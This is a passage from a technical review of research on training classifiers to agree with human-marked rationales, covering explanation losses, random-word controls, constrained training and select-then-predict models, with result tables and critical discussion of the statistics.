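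The third kind, functional tests, used template-based sentences to check one ability at a time, such as handling negation, typos or names. Training with gradient times input lowered the failure rate on both tasks. Results for attention were mixed, and UNIREX made more errors than the label-only model.

The researchers suggest that UNIREX did poorly because they had trained it for agreement and accuracy but not for faithfulness, which is consistent with the requirement that saliency be faithful. A learned scorer can lower the explanation loss by imitating annotators while the classifier relies on other words. In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) also learn which words to select, but they let the training signal pass through the selection step, so the selector and the classifier learn together. They report better accuracy, agreement and faithfulness on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution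 data.

### Word lists, partial annotation and annotators' time

Marking every training text is expensive, so Joshi and colleagues tried cheaper substitutes on the sentiment task. One was to mark any word in a general list of sentiment words. With gradient times input and MAE, the word lists did about as well as individual human marks on unseen datasets, scoring 94.1 against 94.6 on Yelp and 95.8 against 95.5 on Movie Reviews. They also gave higher consistency on the contrast sets, at 83.5 per cent. On the functional tests, however, only one of the word-list settings beat the label-only model.

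A word list marks "enchanting" in every review, even in the phrase "not enchanting at all", and contains no information about why a particular text deserves its label. Since word lists still produce OOD gains on sentiment, those gains don't require the model to learn how a person judged each text.

Another option was to mark only some of the texts. If agreement drives the improvement, more human marks should generally help more. Accuracy on Movie Reviews was 89.8 per cent with no texts marked, 92.4 with a random 5 per cent marked, 86.2 with 15 per cent, 89.8 with 50 per cent and 95.5 with all of them. When the marked 5 per cent were instead the texts on which a model trained only on labels had its lowest top saliency scores, accuracy was 96.5, slightly higher than with every text marked. Accuracy did not rise steadily as more texts were marked at random, though standard deviations of up to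 nearly 6 points in those samples may hide a steadier trend.

Annotators can also spend their time labelling more examples instead of marking rationales. Joshi and colleagues timed crowdworkers on 200 SST sentences, then built training sets sized to fit different time budgets. Every set started from the same 1,000 labelled sentences. The extra time went into labelling new sentences, marking rationales in the existing ones, or doing both for new sentences. They conclude that time spent on rationales improves out-of-distribution performance more than the same time spent on labels. Zaidan and colleagues found that marking rationales roughly doubled annotation time, so a comparison that accounts for this time is more useful to a developer than one that ignores it.

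### Trading accuracy for agreement

A model can be trained to agree with human rationales without including saliency in the loss. For *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco combined the usual loss on the full text with a second loss. The second loss rewards the model for scoring the correct label higher when given only the human rationale, such as "romance was enchanting", than when given random words from the same text. They then used LIME or SHAP to measure how well the model's explanations agreed with the human rationales. Because the loss uses neither method, the model can't raise its agreement score by learning to fit one of them.

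The researchers produced 30 versions of each classifier by varying the weights of the two losses. For DistilBERT trained on HateXplain, more weight on rationales generally meant higher agreement, lower accuracy on HateXplain and higher accuracy on HatEval. This trend across versions is better evidence than a single improved model would be. The larger of the two reported gains on HatEval was 1.32 points, and it came with a 3.64-point drop in accuracy on HateXplain.

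Those OOD gains are small, and Resck and colleagues don't report how uncertain the gains are. They trained only the final classification layer, using a deterministic procedure, so there is no variance across seeds to compare the gains with, but the gains could still depend on which tweets are in the test set. The 30 versions also share the same frozen language model and training texts, so they aren't 30 independent confirmations.

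Training can also raise a model's agreement with people while making it a much worse classifier. On HateXplain, a simple model based on word frequencies gained 7.0 points in agreement (AUPRC) but lost 9.4 points in accuracy. With the same method, DistilBERT and a smaller version of BERT each lost only 0.8 points in accuracy. On tweets, all three models improved slightly on both measures.

### Which tasks and examples benefit

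Gains on a few datasets may not extend to others. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens supervised last-layer attention in four small transformers on 14 versions of six datasets, training each combination three times. The tasks included sentiment, hate speech, entailment, finding arguments, and detecting certain kinds of phrases or names in a sentence.

| Model | Versions with a higher average score | Of these, consistent across runs |
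|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 83% |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 43% |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 25% |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0% |

The average improved in 27 of the 56 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance. An improvement counted as "consistent" if its 95 per cent interval, estimated by resampling the three runs, was entirely above zero. Only ten comparisons met that standard, and the researchers advise caution because there were just three runs.

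The largest gain they highlight came when BERT was tested on new topics. In the argument task, a model decides whether a sentence contains an argument about a given topic, such as the minimum wage. Attention supervision raised BERT's F1 by about 1 per cent when the test sentences covered the same topics as the training data, and by 14 per cent when they covered new ones, nearly closing the gap between the two settings. An advocate of agreement would hope for this result, since a model can otherwise learn the vocabulary of a topic instead of the signs of an argument. But Pythia and GPT-Neo did not benefit on either version, and this was the only one of the 14 designed to test a change of domain.

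Kamp and colleagues found that, in tasks where supervision worked well, three of the four models improved most on texts where the rationale alone produced a much less confident prediction than the full text. They had expected nearly the opposite, that rationales would help most when the marked words alone were enough to predict the label. In the texts where models improved most, the unmarked context apparently mattered too.

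Part of the pattern may follow from the measure. The researchers illustrate sufficiency with the probability of the true label, not the predicted one. Confidence can fall sharply only if the model gives the true label a high probability on the full text, so the model usually gets such texts right, while it often gets wrong the texts where confidence rises sharply, because that probability must start low. In the task where supervision helped BERT most, the supervised model was right 62 percentage points more often in the top tenth of texts than in the bottom tenth, but we can't credit that gap entirely to the rationales.

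### Agreement as a reward

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to Qwen2.5-VL, a generative model that writes out its reasoning before answering questions about pictures. The researchers trained the model first on examples of reasoning and then by reinforcement learning on 8,080 questions, each with a box drawn around the relevant part of the picture. Their saliency method traces how information flows from the picture through the written reasoning to the answer.

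For each question, the model generates eight responses. A response earns one point for the right format, one for a correct answer, and up to one for the share of its saliency inside the box. A correct, well-formatted response with 40 per cent of its saliency in the box earns 2.4 points, and one with 20 per cent earns 2.2. Training makes responses with above-average points more likely.

Adding the saliency reward raised the average score on nine benchmarks by 1.5 per cent. A version rewarded only for saliency scored 0.6 per cent below the full method, which was better than a version rewarded only for correct answers and format. This is some of the most direct evidence that human-marked regions are a useful training signal, but the tables give a single figure per model, so the gain can't be compared with the variation between random seeds.

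The robustness tests compare the finished 7-billion-parameter model with the original Qwen model.

| Test | Original model | Saliency-R1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is an object in the picture?), clean | 86.7 | 88.1 | +1.4 |
| POPE, strong noise | 81.1 | 83.2 | +2.1 |
| MME (14 kinds of visual task), clean | 2,302 | 2,385 | +83 |
| MME, strong noise | 2,223 | 2,252 | +29 |
| VQA-RAD (medical images) | 73.1 | 75.4 | +2.3 |
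| ReasonVQA (questions needing several steps) | 42.2 | 56.9 | +14.7 |

Saliency-R1 scores higher in every comparison, but noise widens its lead on POPE and narrows it on MME. Strong background noise lowers both models' accuracy by 15.4 points, which doesn't support Gong and colleagues' claim that background noise harms their model less. The gain on ReasonVQA is too large to be chance, even with only 500 questions, but Saliency-R1 had also trained on over 270,000 reasoning examples, which could explain much of its advantage on questions that need several steps. Isolating the effect of agreement on robustness would require running these tests on the version trained without the saliency reward.

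### Why a joint rise does not identify the cause

These experiments have an advantage over comparisons of existing models because the researchers chose $\lambda$ themselves. If accuracy rises by more than the variation between seeds, the added loss caused the rise. It may also have caused a rise in agreement. But the higher agreement didn't necessarily produce the higher accuracy, since one change in training can have two separate effects.

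An explanation loss has effects besides changing a model's agreement with human rationales. It limits how closely the model can fit the labels, which may reduce overfitting regardless of which words people marked. It may make training steadier, as the smaller standard deviations in ER-Test suggest. It can also spread attention over more words, as in the Spielberg example, where the correction mostly evened out attention within a phrase the model already used.

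The influence can also run in the other direction. Gong and colleagues measured the share of saliency inside the human-drawn boxes at several stages.

| Training | Saliency inside the box |
|---|---|
| Original model | 19.3% |
| After training on reasoning examples | 23.7% |
| Reinforcement learning without the saliency reward | 25.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with the saliency reward | 30.1% |

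More than half of the total increase in agreement occurred without any reward for it. Learning to answer better apparently made the model look at more relevant parts of the picture, so agreement and accuracy would be correlated even if agreement had no effect on accuracy.

Accuracy and agreement can also change in opposite directions. VisFIS improved OOD accuracy but lowered agreement below that of the label-only model, while the word-frequency model gained agreement and lost accuracy. To separate the possible causes, researchers have to keep the added loss but replace the human-marked tokens with randomly chosen ones, and measure the trained model's agreement using a saliency method that was not part of the loss.

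## Control experiments on why training with rationales helps

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether training on rationales changes what a classifier relies on by inspecting their models with saliency methods not used in training. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, replaced the human-marked words with random ones. Both groups found that a model can improve without relying more on the words people marked, though Herrewijnen and colleagues also found a case in which the human marks clearly mattered.

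### Guided and non-guided attribution

Guided attribution is the saliency method used in the explanation loss. Any other saliency method applied to the trained model is non-guided. The guided method's agreement with human rationales should rise because training rewards it. If the model has come to rely more on the words that humans marked, agreement should also rise under non-guided methods.

A model's explanation can match the human rationale while its prediction still draws on unmarked words if the guided method covers only part of the network. Suppose a model has two layers, and a person marked only "enchanting" in the Spielberg review. In the lower layer, the position of "enchanting" directs 90 per cent of its attention to "Spielberg" and 10 per cent to itself. In the top layer, the classification token attends only to "enchanting". Top-layer attention then matches the human mark perfectly,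 and the explanation loss is zero, but the representation at "enchanting" already contains a good deal of information from "Spielberg".

Attention rollout would detect this. It averages each layer's attention matrix $A_l$ with the identity matrix $I$, to allow for the connection that carries each token's earlier representation forward, and multiplies the results across all $L$ layers:

$$\tilde{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}A_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \tilde{A}_L \cdots \tilde{A}_2\,\tilde{A}_1 .$$

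If the classification token attends only to itself in the lower layer, it keeps half of the rollout weight. "Enchanting" gets 0.275 and "Spielberg" 0.225, so the director's name has 45 per cent of the weight on words. A loss based on rollout can't reach zero until training changes the lower layer as well. Ferreira and colleagues make the same point using the gradient, which for rollout has an extra term that reaches the attention weights of every lower layer. They call methods like rollout global and top-layer attention local.

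### Training on one method and checking with five others

Ferreira and colleagues trained BigBird, the transformer that Joshi and colleagues had used, on 6,920 SST sentences. They tested it on four OOD collections: Movie Reviews, IMDB, Yelp, and Amazon reviews of films and television. They ran each setting with 15 random seeds. The explanation loss was mean absolute error with $\lambda = 1$, applied to either top-layer attention, attention rollout, or gradient times input.

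They measured agreement with these three methods and three others. ALTI estimates how much each token contributes to the output of each attention layer, then combines the layers much as rollout does. DecompX splits every representation into parts from each input token and follows those parts through the network. One version of DecompX stops before the classification head, the final component that turns the representation into a label, and the other includes it. In the team's own sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests, ALTI and DecompX were the most faithful of the six, so they are a reasonable check on the others.

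The table gives the AUC against the human rationales on SST.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient × input | ALTI | DecompX with head | DecompX without head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.356 | 0.279 | 0.507 | 0.590 | 0.585 | 0.575 |
| Guided by attention | 0.786 | 0.279 | 0.506 | 0.645 | 0.584 | 0.578 |
| Guided by rollout | 0.370 | 0.287 | 0.508 | 0.602 | 0.586 | 0.574 |
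| Guided by gradient × input | 0.446 | 0.276 | 0.538 | 0.617 | 0.580 | 0.576 |

The label-only model's agreement score ranges from 0.279 to 0.590 depending on the saliency method, so we can learn little about the model from a single score. The dataset matters just as much. Top-layer attention is well below chance on SST, at 0.356, but reaches 0.700 on Movie Reviews.

Guiding top-layer attention raised its AUC from 0.356 to 0.786 but barely changed the AUC of rollout, gradient times input and both versions of DecompX. When the researchers measured agreement in each layer, it rose only in the top one. For each non-guided method, the rankings for supervised and label-only models were about as similar as the rankings for two label-only models with different seeds. The researchers conclude that the model "hacks" the loss, as in the two-layer example, by continuing to use unmarked words in layers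 that the loss doesn't cover.

ALTI is a partial exception, because its score rises from 0.590 to 0.645. Standard deviations over 15 runs are below 0.03, so the increase is too large to be due to the choice of random seeds. ALTI includes the top-layer attention weights in its calculation, so its rise may only reflect how training changed them. However, DecompX also includes those weights, and its score doesn't change.

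The classifiers did improve on OOD data. The table shows macro-F1 with standard deviations across seeds.

| Training | SST test (ID) | Movie Reviews | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.36 ± 0.48 | 91.01 ± 4.38 | 94.41 ± 0.99 | 91.20 ± 1.63 | 83.89 ± 0.89 |
| Guided by attention | 94.33 ± 0.72 | 93.10 ± 2.44 | 95.09 ± 0.44 | 91.87 ± 1.10 | 84.10 ± 0.56 |
| Guided by rollout | 94.09 ± 0.82 | 92.72 ± 2.71 | 94.77 ± 0.66 | 91.88 ± 0.99 | 84.15 ± 0.47 |
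| Guided by gradient × input | 94.13 ± 0.56 | 91.11 ± 3.37 | 94.72 ± 0.54 | 91.30 ± 1.44 | 84.29 ± 0.92 |

Rollout guidance brought nearly the same OOD gains as attention guidance, yet no saliency method's AUC changed by more than 0.014, including rollout's own. Agreement with human rationales hardly increased, so this can't explain the gains.

Ferreira and colleagues point out that much of the average gain comes from a few label-only runs that did badly. If two of 15 runs score ten points below the rest, they lower the average by 1.3 points, which is more than most of the gaps in the table. A two-sided Welch's t-test on the published figures for attention guidance gives a p-value of about 0.025 for Yelp and above 0.1 for the other three datasets. On Movie Reviews, the standard deviation fell from 4.38 to 2.44, which is as notable as the rise in the mean.

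### Forcing the model to agree

Perhaps agreement would help if the models achieved more of it. In the joint loss, the model can trade agreement for classification performance, and with rollout it apparently did. The explanation loss only fell to 0.064, whereas a model trained on that loss alone reached 0.032. Ferreira and colleagues therefore turned agreement into a condition that the model had to meet:

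$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{task}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{explanation}}(\theta)\le b .$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $b$ is close to the lowest explanation loss the network can reach when trained on that loss alone. The software enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable $\lambda$ that grows while the loss is above $b$ and shrinks once it is below. The researchers kept a version of the model only if its validation explanation loss was within 10 per cent of $b$, which none of the jointly trained models would have achieved.

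| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient × input | ALTI | DecompX with head | DecompX without head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.356 | 0.279 | 0.507 | 0.590 | 0.585 | 0.575 |
| Constrained attention | 0.876 | 0.282 | 0.515 | 0.683 | 0.576 | 0.568 |
| Constrained rollout | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.676 | 0.879 | 0.769 | 0.813 |
| Constrained gradient × input | 0.639 | 0.429 | 0.815 | 0.748 | 0.613 | 0.648 |

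Constrained attention still barely affects DecompX. Moving from joint training to constrained training, a stronger version of the same treatment, raised the AUC of top-layer attention from 0.786 to 0.876 but lowered F1 on all four OOD collections, including from 93.10 to 90.59 on Movie Reviews and from 91.87 to 90.65 on IMDB. If agreement in the top layer had produced the earlier gains, increasing it should have raised F1 further, or at least not lowered it.

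Constrained rollout, by contrast, raises agreement under all six saliency methods. Under DecompX without the head, agreement rises from 0.575 to 0.813. This is good evidence that the model now relies more on the marked words. The effect also appears on new data, but it is weaker. On 50 short Yelp reviews, the same measure rises from 0.603 to 0.679. Llama 3 proposed the rationales for these reviews, and the researchers corrected them.

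These models were also worse classifiers. With constrained rollout, F1 on IMDB fell from 91.20 to 89.19. Ferreira and colleagues infer that how much a model relies on marked words is disconnected from its OOD robustness, and suggest that a model can rely on these words too much. The losses on each dataset complicate that interpretation.

| Test data | Mean tokens | Change in F1, constrained rollout | Change in F1, constrained gradient × input |
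|---|---|---|---|
| SST (ID) | 25 | −3.25 | −2.77 |
| Amazon | 107 | −2.45 | −3.94 |
| Yelp | 168 | −2.01 | −5.42 |
| IMDB | 288 | −2.01 | −7.85 |
| Movie Reviews | 786 | −1.45 | −15.21 |

With rollout, performance drops most on SST itself and slightly less on the OOD collections, so the constraint made the model worse at sentiment in general. This shows that forcing a model to use the marked words hurts performance, but not that it makes the model more fragile under distribution shift. With gradient times input, the drop grows steadily with the length of the text. A rule for distributing saliency that the model learned on 25-token sentences may not suit reviews 30 times as long. These models were also unstable. Only about one seed in three kept both losses low, and the standard deviation on Movie Reviews was 15 points.

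### Predicting which run will do well

The label-only models are a useful test of whether agreement predicts OOD performance. Their F1 varies between seeds by about half a point on SST and by more than four points on Movie Reviews, so ID performance leaves much of the OOD variation unexplained. Ferreira and colleagues plotted OOD F1 against ID F1 and against ID agreement, measured with DecompX, and saw no clear correlation with either. The result was the same with other OOD datasets, saliency methods and measures of agreement, and for the models guided by attention and rollout.

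They then measured agreement on the OOD texts, using gradient times input on Movie Reviews and the 50 Yelp reviews. A correlation should be easier to find here, because these are the texts on which the model succeeds or fails. Again they found no correlation between agreement and F1.

They present these results as scatter plots, without correlation coefficients. With 15 runs in a group, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so they could have missed a modest link. They acknowledge that all the models come from one pretrained network, that sentiment is the only task, and that ALTI and DecompX need too much memory or time for the long film reviews. They think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently, but they didn't test any.

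### Earlier controls with images

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) had already tested random supervision on questions about pictures in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. They studied HINT and SCR, two training methods that reward a model for being sensitive to the regions people consider relevant. Both methods had improved accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CPv2, a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test data.

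| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant (human scores inverted) | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn in every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

HINT worked just as well when it was trained on random or irrelevant regions as when it was trained on human regions. These versions also tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. The human-region version and the others were both right or both wrong on 90 to 92 per cent of questions, compared with 84 per cent for the human-region version and the baseline.

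Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to forgetting. HINT lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84.0 to 73.9 per cent, which suggests that the model had partly unlearned which answers are common. This helps when the common answers change at test time but hurts when they stay the same, as on VQAv2, where HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 per cent. To test the explanation, they replaced saliency with a loss that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, even when the answer is right. With this loss applied to just 1 per cent of the training data, the model reached 48.9 per cent accuracy on VQA-CPv2.

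VisFIS shows that random evidence doesn't always work as well as real evidence, but it needed real evidence mainly for its sufficiency objective, which doesn't use saliency. HINT and SCR only adjust saliency, so they are closer to the explanation losses used for text.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, asked whether models that generalise better also have better-placed saliency. They trained image classifiers with several methods that discourage using anything outside a region drawn by an expert. In artificial pictures, where the class depended on the number of crosses but a box in the corner also revealed it, saliency and generalisation improved together. On medical images, where the disease was correlated with the hospital or the camera view, the methods improved generalisation, but the improvement did not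 correspond strongly to how far saliency moved into the expert's region.

Even on the artificial pictures, one model generalised well to intact images although its saliency fell partly on the box. It had trained on images in which the pixels outside the marked region were shuffled, so the box could never become a cue. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of the image. A difference in contrast between two scanners, for example, would affect every pixel, including those in the diseased area. Text has similar cues, such as a reviewer's general style, that marking words cannot exclude.

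### Random words instead of human rationales

Herrewijnen and colleagues applied the random control to text. They trained BERT and DeBERTa on sentiment (the IMDb reviews with Zaidan and colleagues' rationales, and SST), hate speech (HateXplain) and stance detection, the task of deciding whether a text is for or against a topic. The training data for stance detection, VAST, consists of comments from the *New York Times* website. They used samples of 100, 200 and 500 texts as well as the full training sets, with three seeds per setting.

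The researchers guided the classification token's last-layer attention. For the random control, they picked as many random tokens in each text as humans had marked, avoiding the marked ones where possible. This is a harsh control, because the loss pulls attention towards words that people did not consider evidence. Another control used an entropy loss, which rewards spreading attention over the whole text.

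None of the five measures of the mismatch was best throughout, so the table averages BERT's macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, over all five. DynaSent-2 contains sentences people wrote to fool a sentiment classifier. Ethos and Dynahate are hate-speech datasets, and PStance and SemEval contain tweets about politicians and public issues.

| Training data | Test data | Labels only | Human rationales | Random words |
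|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 IMDb reviews | IMDb (ID) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 500 IMDb reviews | DynaSent-2 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 500 IMDb reviews | Yelp | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| All 1,472 IMDb reviews | DynaSent-2 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| All of SST | Yelp | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| All of HateXplain | Ethos | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| All of HateXplain | Dynahate | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| All of VAST | PStance | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
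| All of VAST | SemEval | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

With 500 reviews, the gains are large, but training with random words as rationales produces nearly all of them. Without this control, a 23-point improvement on DynaSent-2 would have looked like strong evidence for human rationales. With the full training sets, human rationales often beat random words by a point or two, but three seeds are too few to establish a difference that small. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* compares attention supervision only with training without it, so BERT's large gain on unfamiliar topics in that study could also have little to do with which words people marked.

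The label-only model's score of 0.74 on IMDb has a standard deviation of 0.16. Three runs scoring 0.85, 0.85 and 0.51 would produce about this mean and deviation, so one run may have failed to learn the task. An automatic search also gave this model a higher learning rate than any supervised model at this sample size, and a higher learning rate can make failed runs more likely. The added loss may have helped mainly by preventing such a failure.

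Attention supervision can also reduce performance. When DeBERTa was trained on all the IMDb reviews, human rationales lowered its F1 on the first part of DynaSent (naturally occurring sentences) from 0.70 to between 0.35 and 0.62, depending on the mismatch measure.

As a check with a method that training had not guided, the researchers computed SHAP values for 100 test texts in most settings. For BERT trained on all of SST, human rationales raised the AUC of attention from 0.49 to an average of 0.79, but the AUC of SHAP fell from 0.64 to 0.61 with either human rationales or random words. Ferreira and colleagues found the same pattern using DecompX instead of a perturbation method. With 500 IMDb reviews, SHAP agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.59 with human rationales and to 0.58 with random words. Random words can't have taught the model which words people consider evidence. The supervised models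 had probably learned the task better, and a model that classifies sentiment well uses words that people would mark.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that random words help because they add noise to training, which makes it harder for the model to memorise the training texts. They tested this by shuffling the labels, so that the model could learn them only by memorising. The label-only BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and the label-only DeBERTa after about 70. The models supervised with human or random marks did not, and their loss curves looked much the same with either kind. The result for the entropy loss also fits this explanation. That loss adds no noise, since it pulls attention towards the same even spread in every text, and it brought no benefit, with an F1 of 0.73 on IMDb after training on 500 reviews.

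### When the human marks matter

The ordinary datasets may contain no shortcut strong enough for human rationales to correct, so Herrewijnen and colleagues added one to a set of 500 IMDb reviews by editing the punctuation in 25, 50 or 75 per cent of them. They changed full stops and question marks to exclamation marks in positive reviews, and full stops and exclamation marks to question marks in negative ones. They tested the models on unedited reviews and on reviews with the cue reversed, so that positive ones had question marks. The table shows BERT's macro-F1.

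| Training | Unedited, 25% | Unedited, 50% | Unedited, 75% | Reversed, 25% | Reversed, 50% | Reversed, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Entropy loss | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Human rationales, squared error | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Random words, squared error | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
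| Human rationales, order loss | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words, order loss | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

With squared error as the mismatch measure and the cue in 75 per cent of reviews, human rationales raise F1 on unedited reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, while random words raise it only to 0.57. The random words never included the planted punctuation marks, so both kinds of supervision drew attention away from the cue, but only human rationales also drew it to words that express sentiment. Averaged over all five mismatch measures, F1 is 0.77 with human rationales and 0.60 with random words. With order loss, human rationales have no advantage over random words.

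This success is limited, because the model scores 0.83 on unedited reviews but only 0.01 on reversed ones. It can recognise sentiment, but it still follows the punctuation when the two conflict. Training with human rationales helped BERT classify reviews that lacked the shortcut, but hardly reduced its reliance on the shortcut when it was present.

When half of the reviews had the cue, increasing the weight $\lambda$ of the explanation loss clearly raised F1 on reversed reviews further for models trained on human rationales. DeBERTa was less susceptible to the cue to begin with, and scored 0.51 on reversed reviews when a quarter of its training reviews had it. Using mean absolute error as the explanation loss raised this score to 0.73 with human rationales, compared with 0.52 with random words. The size of these advantages is uncertain because the standard deviations published for the human-rationale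 models are identical for all three shares of edited reviews, which suggests a copying error.

With the cue in 75 per cent of reviews, SHAP's AUC was almost the same for the label-only BERT (0.54) and the one trained on human rationales with squared error (0.55), although the second was far better on unedited reviews. Non-guided checks can therefore miss a useful ability, either because the saliency method doesn't detect it or because it plays no part in the predictions the researchers happened to explain. If the explained reviews contained the planted punctuation, SHAP's result may even have been accurate, since both models relied on the punctuation there.

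### Less overfitting, fewer failed runs or different evidence

The three explanations for the gains make different predictions. If the added loss mainly prevents failed runs, the average should rise because the worst seeds improve, and the gain should shrink once the label-only model trains reliably. Both happened. Supervision roughly halved the spread on Movie Reviews in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, and most of BERT's gain disappeared when it trained on all the IMDb reviews. This benefit is still worth having because a developer can't easily discard the bad runs, whose in-distribution performance looks normal.

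Less overfitting would explain why random marks work, and the shuffled-label test directly supports this explanation. In its simplest form, however, the explanation also predicts better in-distribution scores, and Ferreira and colleagues' supervised models showed no such improvement on SST. To account for that result, the loss would have to reduce the fit to peculiarities that SST's training and test sentences share but other reviews lack. The forgetting in VQA-CPv2 is similar, since the models lost knowledge that was useful only while the answer frequencies stayed the same. The two explanations also overlap, because overfitting to such peculiarities may be why a run does badly on new data.

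Changing what a model actually relies on requires more. This happened when a constraint covered the whole network, which reduced accuracy, and probably also when the training data contained a strong planted cue outside the human marks. Resck and colleagues' trade-off between accuracy and agreement, which they also measured with non-guided methods, fits the first case.

Neither text study covered natural language inference, where Stacey and colleagues found small gains over 25 seeds. Failed runs are unlikely to explain these gains, because accuracy on SNLI varied little between seeds, but noise still could. Training a version on the same number of random words per sentence pair would show whether the human highlights added anything.

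## Models that classify from selected evidence alone

A full-text classifier trained on human marks can still use the unmarked words, because they remain in its input. A select-then-predict model removes the unselected words before it classifies. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) credits the design to a 2016 paper by Lei and colleagues.

### Selector, mask and classifier

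The selector reads the whole text and gives each token a probability of being evidence. It turns the probabilities into a mask of ones and zeros, and the classifier receives only the tokens with a 1. For "Another Spielberg film. The romance was enchanting.", the mask 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 passes on "romance was enchanting".

Most of these models learn without human rationales. The selector and classifier train together to predict the label, and two penalties keep the selection readable. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) describes one that holds the share of selected tokens near a target $\alpha$ and another that discourages scattered words. With mask values $m_1,\dots,m_n$, a typical loss is

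$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i m_i-\alpha\right| + \lambda_2\sum_{i>1}|m_i-m_{i-1}| .$$

The mask above switches between 0 and 1 once. Selecting "Spielberg" and "enchanting" instead would switch three times and cost more.

This design tests more cleanly what a prediction depends on, because the classifier can't use "Spielberg" if it never receives the word. The classifier has also trained on fragments like the ones it receives, unlike a full-text model in a sufficiency test.

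However, a model classifies from selected evidence alone only if the other words are masked before the classifier processes the text. In *Less Is Moral* (2026), a selector trained on human rationales only adjusts the weights the model uses to average its token representations. The encoder has already mixed information from unmarked words into those representations.

Even with a strict mask, the selector reads the whole text and may base its selection on spurious cues. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, "Iran" determines the label although the classifier receives only "disappointed". Joint training can also create a shortcut that the data did not contain. Suppose the selector passes on "film" for positive reviews and "the" for negative ones. The classifier can then label every review correctly from two words unrelated to sentiment. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) warns that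 such spurious correlations can arise even in clean datasets.

### Inserting a distracting sentence

*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a selector can protect the classifier from irrelevant text. The selectors chose whole sentences in FEVER, MultiRC and the question-answering dataset SQuAD, and single tokens in reviews of the appearance of beers and the cleanliness of hotels.

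They added one sentence to each test text without changing the right answer. Adding random words or a sentence from Wikipedia lowered scores by only about 1 to 2 per cent. The strongest version added a sentence that resembled the real evidence. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", the added sentence was "Jason Bourne was unmarried", and for a positive beer review it was "The tea looks horrible".

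Two of the models learned to select evidence without human rationales. The bottleneck model limits how much information the selection carries, and SPECTRA finds the best selection within a fixed budget. The table gives accuracy, or F1 for SQuAD, before and after the strongest insertion, averaged over insertions at the start and end of the text. The last two columns are for models also trained on human rationales.

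| Task | Full text | Bottleneck | SPECTRA | Full text, supervised | Bottleneck, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 | 91.9 → 77.1 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 | 71.5 → 64.0 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 | 87.0 → 57.3 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 | – | – |
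| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 | – | – |

Based on how far scores drop, Chen and colleagues conclude that select-then-predict models are generally more robust on four of the five tasks. The final scores are less favourable, since the full-text model still scores highest on SQuAD after the insertion and the models finish within about a point of one another on MultiRC. Some of the smaller drops reflect lower starting scores. The clear successes are both selectors on beer reviews and the bottleneck model on FEVER.

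The bottleneck model's F1 on SQuAD also depended on where the sentence was added. It fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last.

### Agreement and accuracy fall by different amounts

The researchers also scored each selection against the human rationale before and after the insertion.

| Model and task | Agreement | Accuracy or F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, FEVER | 36.9 → 30.3 | 87.8 → 82.6 |
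| Bottleneck, supervised, FEVER | 50.6 → 44.3 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| Bottleneck, supervised, MultiRC | 36.1 → 22.7 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| Bottleneck, supervised, SQuAD | 99.5 → 97.8 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
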